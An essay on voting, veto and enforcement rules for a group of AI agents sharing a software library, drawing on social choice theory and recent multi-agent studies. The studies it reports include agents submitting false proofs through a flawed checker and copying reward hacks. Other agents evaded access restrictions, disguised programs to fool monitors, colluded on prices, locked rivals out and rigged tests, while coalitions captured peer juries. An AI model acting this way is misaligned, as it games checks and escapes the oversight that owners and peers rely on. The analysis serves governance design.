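Suppose all 100 agents vote on two proposals, and each may support both. Proposal A is the new routine without the safety check. Proposal B has one check per file and keeps old programs working for another year.

| Coalition | Supports A | Supports B |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 50 of 55 | 33 of 55 |
| Security | 2 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Compatibility | 1 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Total | 53 of 100 | 60 of 100 |

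Both proposals have a simple majority, so the protocol also needs a way to choose between them. B wins if the protocol picks the proposal with more supporters. But if everyone who supports A prefers it to B, A wins a direct contest by at least 53 to 47. Under a two-thirds rule, both proposals fail. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) also uses thresholds of 50%, 66% and 100% for agreement between agents. Every agent counts equally under such thresholds, whatever its coalition.

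Requiring a majority in every coalition changes the result. A fails because it has almost no support outside the speed coalition, while B passes with 60% in each.

Polis uses a softer version of the same idea. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* describes a score that estimates, for each group, the probability that a random member agrees with a statement, then multiplies the estimates:

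score = product over all groups of (agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)

Adding 1 to the numerator and 2 to the denominator makes the estimate one half when a group has not voted, and makes estimates from very few votes less extreme. A's score is 51/57 × 3/32 × 2/17, or about 0.010, and B's is 34/57 × 19/32 × 10/17, or about 0.208.

Polis uses the score to rank statements, so a closing rule based on it would need a minimum score. With three coalitions, a natural choice is 0.125, which is the score when half of each coalition agrees. B then passes and A fails.

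This rule can reject a proposal that most agents want. A compromise supported by all 55 speed agents and all 30 security agents, but none of the 15 compatibility agents, would score only 0.056, although it would have 25 more supporters than B. The compatibility agents don't have a strict veto, however. If two of them changed their minds, the compromise would pass the minimum, and if three did, it would overtake B.

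### Copying, splitting and switching

Because agents are easy to copy, a coalition can win a simple majority vote without persuading anyone. If the security coalition copies each of its members once, it has 60 votes, four of them for A. Support for A falls from 53 of 100 votes to 55 of 130, or 42%, so A loses its majority. If instead each speed agent made two copies of itself, A would have 153 of 210 votes, enough to pass under a two-thirds rule.

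Rules that count by coalition are much less vulnerable to copying, because copies leave the percentages within each coalition unchanged. When the security coalition doubles, A's Polis score falls only from 0.0099 to 0.0085. But these rules reward agents for changing the coalitions.

If every coalition has a veto, the security coalition can gain a second one by splitting in two. Splitting also helps minorities inside a coalition. The 12 security agents who oppose B lost to the other 18, but they could block B by registering as a separate coalition. So could the six compatibility agents who oppose it. If every agent may form its own coalition, every proposal needs unanimous support.

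Splitting also distorts the Polis score. If the security coalition divides into two groups of 15, each with nine supporters of B, B's score drops from 0.208 to 0.121, below the minimum. One correction is to take the cube root of the score for three groups and the fourth root for four. B then scores about 0.59 with or without the split, but after the split half of the factors would still come from security agents.

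Agents can also switch coalitions. Suppose 27 of the speed agents who support A register as security agents and another 14 as compatibility agents. A now has a majority in every coalition, with the same 53 supporters as before: 9 of 14 speed agents, 29 of 57 security agents and 15 of 29 compatibility agents. A rule meant to protect minorities therefore gives little protection if agents can choose their coalition freely.

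### Votes for owners or verified people

The simplest precaution is to fix the list of voters and coalitions before anyone files a proposal. This stops agents from copying themselves or switching coalitions at the last minute, although they can still do either in advance. It also excludes agents that join later, even if they have found a serious fault.

A stronger remedy is to give each owner a fixed number of votes to divide among its agents. If the bank has 50 votes, copying its agents only divides those votes further. But the owners have to agree on how many votes each one gets. Equal shares favour an owner that contributes little, while shares based on contributions favour whoever is already dominant. Two owners with equal shares can also tie, and an owner may register a subsidiary to get a second share.

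An open system could give votes to verified people. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had no identity checks, and a researcher at the security company Wiz traced 1.5 million registered agents to about 17,000 people, or roughly 88 each. This account comes from Realeyes, a company with a commercial interest in identity checks. One vote per person would remove the advantage of having more agents. However, somebody has to collect and protect the identity data, people without suitable documents may lose their vote, and others may rent theirs out. In the library, where the owners are companies, counting verified employees would favour the larger employer.

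A different approach accepts that some voters may be fake and requires more votes to change the status quo. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) describes two goals. Safety means that fake voters can't change the status quo against the will of the real ones, and liveness means that real voters can still change it against the will of the fake ones. If a share s of the votes is fake, a proposal needs more than (1 + s)/2 of all votes to be sure of a majority among real voters. Real voters have 1 − s of the votes, so they can exceed that threshold on their own only if s is below one third, which is also the limit the paper reports.

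This remedy doesn't help against the security coalition's copies, which were meant to block a change. With 30 copies among 130 voters, a proposal needs more than 80 votes. B gets 78 if each copy votes like its original, so it fails although 60 of the 100 original agents support it. (Reputation weights could help here if new copies start with almost no weight.)

A minimum size for coalitions would limit splitting, but no minimum works well in the library. If it is 15, the 30 security agents can still form two coalitions. If it is 16, the compatibility agents lose the protection that the rule was supposed to give them.

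### When majorities contradict each other

When agents vote on reasons as well as on the decision, the way a protocol counts support can also make a group contradict itself. Suppose everyone agrees that the library should adopt a new routine if and only if one check per file is safe enough and old programs can adapt within a year.

| Coalition | Safe enough? | Can old programs adapt? | Adopt it? |
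|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (55 agents) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Security (30 agents) | No | Yes | No |
| Compatibility (15 agents) | Yes | No | No |
| Coalitions saying yes | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Agents saying yes | 70 | 85 | 55 |

If each coalition has one vote, the group accepts both reasons for adopting the routine but rejects the routine itself, even though each coalition's own votes are consistent. The same happens if all agents vote and a two-thirds majority is required. A simple majority of agents avoids the problem here only because the 55 speed agents agree on everything and decide every question.

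List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, use the term "discursive dilemma" for cases where majority votes on related questions produce inconsistent group judgments. Legal scholars had already noticed the problem in courts, where a majority of judges can find that a contract was valid and a majority can find that the defendant breached it, while only a minority finds the defendant liable.

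List and Pettit prove that changing the voting threshold cannot fully solve the problem. No rule can at once accept every combination of views that individually consistent voters might hold, treat all voters equally, treat all questions the same way, and always give a complete, consistent set of answers that includes everything those answers imply.

The table shows why. Two coalitions believe that the routine is safe enough, two believe that old programs can adapt, and two believe that at least one of these claims is false. A rule that treats voters and questions equally must accept all three statements or none. If it accepts all three, the group contradicts itself. If it accepts none, a complete set of answers must include the opposite of the third statement, which is that the routine is safe enough and old programs can adapt. But that implies the first two statements, which the group refused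 to accept.

A protocol therefore has to give something up. It could hold votes only on the reasons and derive the decision from them. The library would then adopt the routine, with a clear justification, although two of the three coalitions oppose it. This method also invites dishonest votes, since the security coalition could block adoption by claiming that old programs can't adapt. If the protocol holds a vote only on the decision, the routine fails, and the record can list each coalition's reasons but no joint ones.

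A higher threshold can prevent contradictions but may leave questions unanswered. List and Pettit report that requiring more than (k − 1)/k of the votes prevents contradictions among k linked questions. With three questions, that means more than two thirds. Each reason in the table has the support of exactly two thirds of the coalitions, so neither passes.

Discussion can remove the dilemma by changing the pattern of views. If tests persuade the security coalition that the routine is safe enough, two coalitions answer yes to all three questions. More generally, majority voting is consistent if an odd number of voters can be arranged in a line so that, on every question, all those who say yes are on one side of all those who say no. The majority then always agrees with the voter in the middle. The three coalitions in the table cannot be ordered this way.

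The group could also appoint an authority to resolve contradictions. Software can detect when a set of answers is inconsistent, so inconsistency is a good trigger for involving the owners. For the library, a sensible procedure would be to name the factual questions in advance, settle as many as possible with tests, and send any remaining contradiction to the owners.

Consistency also matters for accountability. In *Q&A*, an interview with Franklin and Rachman (2026), List compares AI systems to corporations, which can be liable for harm even if no individual employee is. If the library's owners face a liability claim, they will find it hard to defend a record whose reasons contradict its decision.

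### Vetoes between human communities

Countries divided by language, religion or region have long counted support by group. Switzerland requires a double majority for constitutional amendments, which means most voters and most cantons must approve. In 2020, 50.7% of voters supported a proposal to make companies liable for abuses abroad, but it failed because most cantons rejected it.

Members of the Northern Ireland Assembly register as unionist, nationalist or other. For certain decisions, a proposal can pass with 60% of all votes if it also has at least 40% among both unionists and nationalists. If this rule applied to all three library coalitions, B would pass with no votes to spare and A would fail.

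Such rules protect groups that would otherwise lose almost every vote. Unionists had a majority in every Northern Ireland parliament from 1921 to 1972, so nationalists had little hope of winning by persuasion. The compatibility agents are in a similar position if the 55 speed agents always vote together. But unlike people, agents can be copied, and an owner can change an agent's outlook by editing its instructions, whereas human communities usually change slowly. Group vetoes may therefore work better when held by owners than by coalitions based on outlook.

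Human politicians have also switched groups. In 2001, members of the Alliance Party, who normally registered as "other", temporarily registered as unionists to help elect a First Minister. Registered groups also disadvantage people who fit into neither community, because the votes of "other" members don't count towards the 40% thresholds. An agent that shares no coalition's outlook would have the same problem.

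Vetoes can block decisions that have little to do with protecting a community. In 2015 the Northern Ireland Assembly voted narrowly for same-sex marriage, but the largest unionist party blocked it with a minority veto. Power-sharing can also halt a whole government. The main unionist and nationalist parties have to govern together, and withdrawals by one or the other left Northern Ireland without a functioning executive from 2017 to 2020 and again from 2022 to 2024.

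The harm from a deadlock depends on what happens without a decision. Cyprus's 1960 constitution required separate majorities of Greek and Turkish Cypriot representatives for tax laws. Their failure to agree in 1961 left the country without an income tax law. In the library, a veto on the new routine keeps the old one in place, but a veto on renewing an expiring security certificate could stop the library from working. A protocol should therefore list the decisions that a coalition may veto and exclude those needed to keep the library running.

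A veto can also only delay a decision. In Belgium, three quarters of a language group in parliament can suspend a bill that they believe would seriously damage relations between the communities. The government then has 30 days to respond. In the library, 12 of the 15 compatibility agents could have a similar power to suspend a release for one day while the owners review it. They could suspend A, which 14 of them oppose, but not B, which only six oppose. The 12 security agents who oppose B could still split off and suspend it, but only for a day.

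## Whether the rules hold against cheating and coordinated blocs

A coalition's right to suspend a release for a day is useless if the other side can publish the code anyway. The library's rules have to work even when agents cheat, whether individually or as a bloc. A bloc is a set of agents that coordinate their votes or reports to control an outcome.

### What an enforcer has to do

An enforcer may be a jury of agents, a program or an owner. Any enforcer must detect that a rule was broken, identify the agent that broke it, remember the breach, and impose a penalty that the agent or its owner wants to avoid. All four tasks are harder with AI agents than with people.

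Agents are hard to identify because they can disguise themselves and their owners can copy them. In Anthropic's experiment with three agents rewriting the same server software, one agent planned to disguise its program as a rival's so that the rival's monitoring script would leave it running. Digital signatures can prevent such impersonation because only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid one. But a signature does not reveal whether ten accounts belong to one owner, and an expelled agent can return as a new copy under a new name. Penalties must therefore apply to the owner as well as the account.

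Signatures also do little unless someone uses them. Hyland-Wood and colleagues ran one version of their simulated town in which the software signed every action but enforced no rules. It averaged 8.7 crimes per run, compared with 12.3 in the town without signatures. Each version had only three runs, and the results varied so much that the difference means little.

Detection gets harder when agents communicate where the enforcer can't see them. Import AI describes agents, apparently OpenAI's, that were meant to have read-only internet access but left about 18,000 posts on a German wiki, where they pooled answers and swapped tips for evading their restrictions. Closing such channels may not be enough. When Anthropic removed all direct communication between agents competing in a simulated market, they still colluded by matching each other's prices to the penny on a public listings board. A bloc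 in the library could similarly coordinate through its file names or the timing of its proposals.

An agent that keeps no memory between sessions doesn't know it was warned yesterday, and the agents it cheated may not know either. So the software has to keep the record and apply the penalty, as in Johnson's protocol, though its sanctions haven't been tested.

A penalty deters cheating only if it is large enough and matters to the agent. In Hyland-Wood and colleagues' town, threatening another agent earned 80 points of Influence, a score that raised wages, and an offender lost 210 points if a report was proved. But victims and witnesses reported only about a third of crimes, so the expected penalty was about 69 points (0.33 × 210) when the record proved every genuine report, and about 34 when proof depended on witnesses. Both were less than the 80 points gained. Even if every report were proved,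 agents would have had to report at least 38% of threats (80/210) for the average penalty to cancel the gain, and this would deter only offenders that cared about Influence.

Reporting has to be easy, too. In the towns that relied on witnesses, agents reported 16% of crimes when they had to walk to the police station and 33% when they could report from anywhere. Reporting also has to be safe. In the ten runs with easy reporting, offenders committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them. Similarly, if a compatibility agent reports a speed agent, the other 54 speed agents could vote down its next proposal.

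### A hundred agents and a flawed checker

Objectors can meet some of these conditions and still be powerless. In September 2026, Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the case study behind the earlier example of a split over grading software. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro had to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language that lets software check every step of a proof. They could post on a public board, message each other privately and read a shared library of every accepted proof. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that the system would detect it.

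The agents proved 37 conjectures in about an hour. One agent then found a flaw in the checker. Over the next 27 minutes, the group submitted false proofs of the remaining 34, and the checker accepted them all.

The researchers sorted the agents into four groups. Exploiters (9%) used the flaw without hesitation, and converts (5%) held back at first but later used it too. Whistleblowers (24%) refused to use it and protested. The remaining 62% never noticed it, because the problems ran out while they were still working on honest proofs.

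The agents that switched to cheating had reasons that would apply well beyond mathematics. They saw false proofs enter the library without consequence, and one concluded that the warning in its instructions was a bluff. Each problem also closed permanently once an agent submitted an accepted proof, so honest agents kept losing to rivals that had done a fraction of the work.

The whistleblowers detected the breach and identified the offenders. They audited the library, warned others, filed bug reports and demanded that the organisers reopen the problems, and one announced a boycott. But they could not withdraw a proof, exclude a cheat or impose any other penalty, and their complaints went to an address that nobody monitored during the run.

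Almost a quarter of the agents objected without being asked, which is encouraging, but 14 cheaters were enough to end the contest for all 100. Paglieri and colleagues argue that repairing the checker is not enough, because exploiters can look for the next flaw faster than people can fix the last one. They favour giving agents a part in making and enforcing the rules, following Ostrom's principles. Cutting off communication would have been a poor remedy, because the whistleblowers found their evidence in the same library through which the exploit spread.

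### How one accepted cheat spreads

The DeepMind run doesn't show whether agents copied the cheat because it was available or because the system had accepted it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) separated these two explanations in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The rules forbade writing code to fit the test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

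Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams where the record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Whether the cheat was marked as accepted mattered a great deal, but so did seeing a cheat at all. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them also cheated. In another, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the offender reduced cheating from 96% to 68%.

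Warnings worked best when they came early. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled in the record, compared with 82% if it was labelled as accepted. Having more than one objector also helped. When agents could see one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

The order of events therefore matters in a deliberation protocol. If the library accepts objections only after it publishes a change, a warning from the security coalition may come too late to stop others from copying a forbidden shortcut. A minority report could also fail to stop them. In Vaid's experiments, an honest agent's note in the record of accepted work only reduced the number of cheats from 81 to 78 of 84.

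An auditor needs to see what the group rejected and why, but other agents can learn how to cheat from the same record. The library could keep the details of rejected cheats in a log that only auditors can open, but the other agents would then have to trust the auditors' judgment that a penalty was deserved. Nobody yet knows how much this secrecy would help. Vaid proposes testing whether removing rejected cheats stops them from spreading.

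Restarting an agent may remove a habit of cheating, but it also removes any memory of a sanction. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the next problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, respectively.

In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw unlabelled work from six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when the same networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. Models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A library that mixes models may therefore contain some agents that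 resist a cheat and others that almost always copy it.

### Juries with the power to expel

DeepMind's follow-up, "AI Agents Can Self-Govern", appeared on 4 December 2026 and gave the objectors the tools they had lacked. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026) reports more than 200 runs under 37 conditions, again with 100 agents and 71 conjectures, but this time mostly using Gemini 4 models.

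Without governance tools, 44% to 50% of all proofs were fraudulent. When agents could review one another's work and impose sanctions, they retracted every fraudulent proof in the tests and expelled every offender, without sanctioning any honest agent. They had no specific instructions to monitor each other. These tests are much stronger evidence for self-government than the Claude town in Emergence World, because they compare many runs with and without enforcement and some agents actually cheated.

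The tools failed against a dishonest coalition of about half the agents, which could take over the peer juries that decided on sanctions and use them to remove honest agents. Independent juries and designated "police" juries resisted takeover better.

Each design has a different weakness. In the library, a peer jury could be drawn at random from the 100 agents, so the speed coalition would usually have the most seats. An independent jury could come from a company with no stake in the library, but it would know less about the code, and someone would have to choose the company. A police jury would be a small standing group with a special duty to investigate. If a bloc captured this group, it could win every case until someone replaced the members, rather than the single case it would win by capturing a random jury.

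### The arithmetic of jury capture

Suppose software draws a jury of n agents at random and the jury decides by simple majority. Members of the bloc always vote as the bloc wants, and everyone else votes honestly. If the bloc has a share p of all agents, it controls the jury with probability

P = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k jurors from n. For a bloc of 30% and a jury of five, the chances of three, four and five bloc members are 13.2%, 2.8% and 0.2%, which add up to about 16%.

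| Bloc's share of agents | Jury of 5 | Jury of 11 | Jury of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16% | 8% | 3% |
| 45% | 41% | 37% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 59% | 63% | 68% |

(The formula assumes a large population. With only 100 agents, the figures change by up to about two percentage points.)

Enlarging a jury makes a minority bloc less likely to control the verdict and a majority bloc more likely to. This follows from Condorcet's jury theorem, with dishonest votes in place of mistaken ones. If the 55 speed agents acted as a bloc, the library could not protect the other agents by enlarging its juries.

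The result is worse when juries can expel agents, since each wrongful expulsion increases the bloc's share of the next jury pool. If both sides bring the same number of cases, a bloc slightly below half will tend to shrink and one slightly above half will tend to grow. This fits DeepMind's finding that takeovers happened at a share of around 50%.

A smaller bloc can succeed by trying repeatedly. If a bloc of 30% files ten separate complaints against the same compatibility agent, it has an 83% chance of controlling at least one of the ten five-member juries. The protocol therefore needs a limit on repeated complaints, or an appeal. If a jury of five and a separately drawn jury of eleven must both approve an expulsion, the bloc controls both only about 1.3% of the time.

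Requiring four of the five jurors to agree also reduces wrongful expulsions by a bloc of 30%, from 16% to 3%. But honest jurors can then expel a cheat who belongs to the bloc only if they hold at least four seats, which happens 53% of the time. They hold the three seats needed for a simple majority 84% of the time. The library would have to decide which mistake is worse. Four votes are probably better for an expulsion, while a simple majority could be enough to withdraw a piece of code, because the group can easily restore it.

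### Who is responsible for safety

A jury acts only after someone brings a case, and agents in teams often leave problems to others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of a manager and eight programmers. In one task, the agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A missed case would be fatal, treating everyone would be expensive, and no solution could meet both the safety and cost targets.

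With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for software built by teams than for software built by single agents. With Opus 4.7, it was 36 points lower. The teams were less likely to test the complete system, and their agents were more likely to ignore harm they noticed, excuse it or treat it as someone else's job. When Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for whether any agent had tested the system, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, 84% of the average gap disappeared.

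Neither a group chat nor having agents review each other's work reliably helped, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, one programmer who was responsible for the whole system and could change any file. Mythos Preview's gap was only 3 points on a second task, recommending news articles, so a small gap on one task does not guarantee a small gap on another.

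The library could follow this example by making one agent responsible for each release, including confirming that the tests had run and that every open objection had received an answer. However, the agents in Srinivasan and colleagues' study all shared a goal and ran on Claude models. In the library, a lead from the speed coalition could approve its own coalition's release without proper checks, and a lead from the security coalition with power over every file could restore the old check without a vote. It would be safer to appoint a lead from outside the three coalitions and let it delay a release but not rewrite it. The study offers some support for using an outsider. When teams wrote consulting proposals, an ethics lead outside the usual chain of command raised Opus 4.1 teams' ethics scores above the single agent's.

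### Truces and abuses of authority

Agents sometimes settle a conflict without an enforcer. Anthropic ran its experiment on incompatible goals 120 times with each model, for up to four hours per run. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled. In many of the truces, the agents apologised, removed their hostile programs and asked for a person to intervene.

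Mythos 5's result suggests that newer models may need less policing, but in some runs a Mythos agent locked out its rivals before making peace and restoring their access. Anthropic found that more capable models were not necessarily more cooperative and could use force more quickly. The agents could lock one another out only because their accounts had permission to do so.

A truce can also be unfair. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to test which programming language performed best and let the winner take over the project. In one, the agent working in Rust looked for tests that seemed neutral but would favour Rust, while being "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The losing agents accepted the result and gave up on what their users had asked for. In the library, the speed coalition might propose settling the whole dispute with a test of running time, and the security agents'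 owner would probably object to a truce on those terms.

Corruption may depend on the structure of authority as well as on the model. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026) had agents play government institutions, such as a treasury and a parliament, under three structures. An AI judge checked the transcripts for corruption. The table gives the share of runs with at least one clear case of an offence such as bribery, theft, fraud or favouritism.

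| Model | Concentrated executive | Elected parliament, mixed economy | Separated branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 75% | 30% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Vedanta and Kumaraguru conclude that structure matters more than the model, except for models that are corrupt under every structure. Their table only partly supports this. Under the concentrated executive, changing the model from Claude to GPT-5-mini raised the rate from 10% to 75%, as large a change as any effect of structure. Each figure comes from only 8 to 12 runs. The structures also differed in their economies and number of institutions, and the version with separated branches had the most agents, which may have given it the most opportunities for a case to occur.

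The result for Claude is still a useful warning, because its rate of corruption was highest with separated branches, which sound like the safest arrangement. Dividing powers among the library's agents does not guarantee that they will check one another. It would be better to choose a structure by stress-testing it before the agents receive real authority, as Vedanta and Kumaraguru recommend, than by its resemblance to a human constitution.

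### Peers, juries, software and owners

Peers are best placed to notice a breach because they read the same code and messages as the offender. DeepMind's whistleblowers started an audit without being told to. But peers are exposed to retaliation and may copy the offence. They may also expel agents for reasons unrelated to cheating. Rehm's fishing communities often proposed removing a member only because fish were scarce. Peers therefore seem better suited to raising an alarm than to deciding a penalty.

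Separate juries are harder to capture, as long as the bloc cannot join them or influence their selection. An enforcer outside the dispute can also cheat, like the dishonest host in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' work. The jurors should come from more than one owner and preferably run on different models, although Kohli's results suggest that they would still share many errors. A jury also needs someone to carry out its verdict. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues more generally that even the clearest law depends on the voluntary cooperation of police and judges.

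Software removes some of that dependence by blocking forbidden actions. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) describes the usual arrangement. Before an agent's command runs, a separate program receives the agent's identity and role, the requested tool, the target and a count of the agent's recent commands, then allows or blocks the command.

Access limits don't depend on an agent's memory or its fear of punishment, and they give larger blocs no advantage. But they cover only what their designers anticipated. In one of Hyland-Wood and colleagues' runs, the software limited the number of threats, and agents that reached the limit started punching instead. The DeepMind agents' false proofs also got past software meant to stop them. A protocol that relies on access limits needs a way to withdraw decisions when the software turns out to be wrong.

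In *AgentCity* (2026), agents debate and pass operational rules, which become public programs on a blockchain, and other software carries them out. People can then check what the agents are doing without interpreting their reasoning. However, a bloc that wins the vote can still write the rules that the software enforces.

Owners can impose the most lasting penalties. They can shut down an agent, change its instructions or pay damages, and a court can act against them if they refuse. In Hyland-Wood and colleagues' test with three organisations, the host's operator was responsible for the cheating, and no penalty on an agent would have reached the operator. But owners respond slowly, and the DeepMind agents used up every remaining problem in less time than many people take to answer an email. Software would therefore have to suspend the contested work until an owner could review it.

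### Breaches that software cannot check

DeepMind's juries had an advantage over most deliberations because a Lean proof is either valid or invalid. Once the agents know the flaw in the checker, any of them can examine a suspicious proof and show the others what is wrong with it. Only some breaches in the library can be demonstrated this way.

| Breach | What software can establish |
|---|---|
| Publishing code without a vote | That no vote took place, and it can refuse the release |
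| Voting twice from one account | That the second vote is invalid |
| Reporting a false test result | That the test gives a different result, if the code and data are available |
| Hiding an unfavourable test | Usually nothing, unless the test ran on a shared machine |
| Giving an objection an empty answer | That an answer exists, but not whether it addresses the objection |
| Agreeing in secret how to vote | That the votes match, but not why |

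The last row makes blocs especially hard to detect, because agents on the same model often make the same choices without agreeing to. Identical votes are therefore weak evidence of a conspiracy. A rule against voting alike would also punish coalitions for having a shared outlook, which is the reason they exist. The protocol can forbid buying votes or threatening other agents, but enforcing that ban would require messages or payments as proof, and a careful bloc would keep those outside the protocol.

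An AI judge could read the debate and decide whether it was fair, but its errors would be serious if it could impose penalties. Vedanta and Kumaraguru compared their corruption judge with human annotators on 200 passages. About 18% of the passages it flagged were not corrupt according to the human majority, and it missed about 26% of the passages the majority considered corrupt. A judge might do worse at detecting "failing to engage with an argument", which is vaguer than a fairly familiar offence like corruption.

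A bloc can also exploit vague offences. The speed coalition could accuse the compatibility agents of obstruction whenever they object, and a captured jury could agree. No one can check a charge of obstruction mechanically, so the captured jury's verdict might look just like an honest one. If the jury were ruling on a mathematical proof instead, anyone could rerun the proof checker and expose a false verdict.

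The library can reduce the problem by replacing duties of fairness with required acts that software can verify. It could require all performance tests to run on shared machines that record every result, which would make unfavourable tests harder to hide. It could let the agent that raised an objection mark the answer as adequate or inadequate, and send disputed answers to a jury from outside the coalitions. Breaches that are a matter of judgement could lead to a delay or a second debate, with expulsion reserved for breaches that anyone can check. An agent could still follow all of these rules without considering the other side's arguments.
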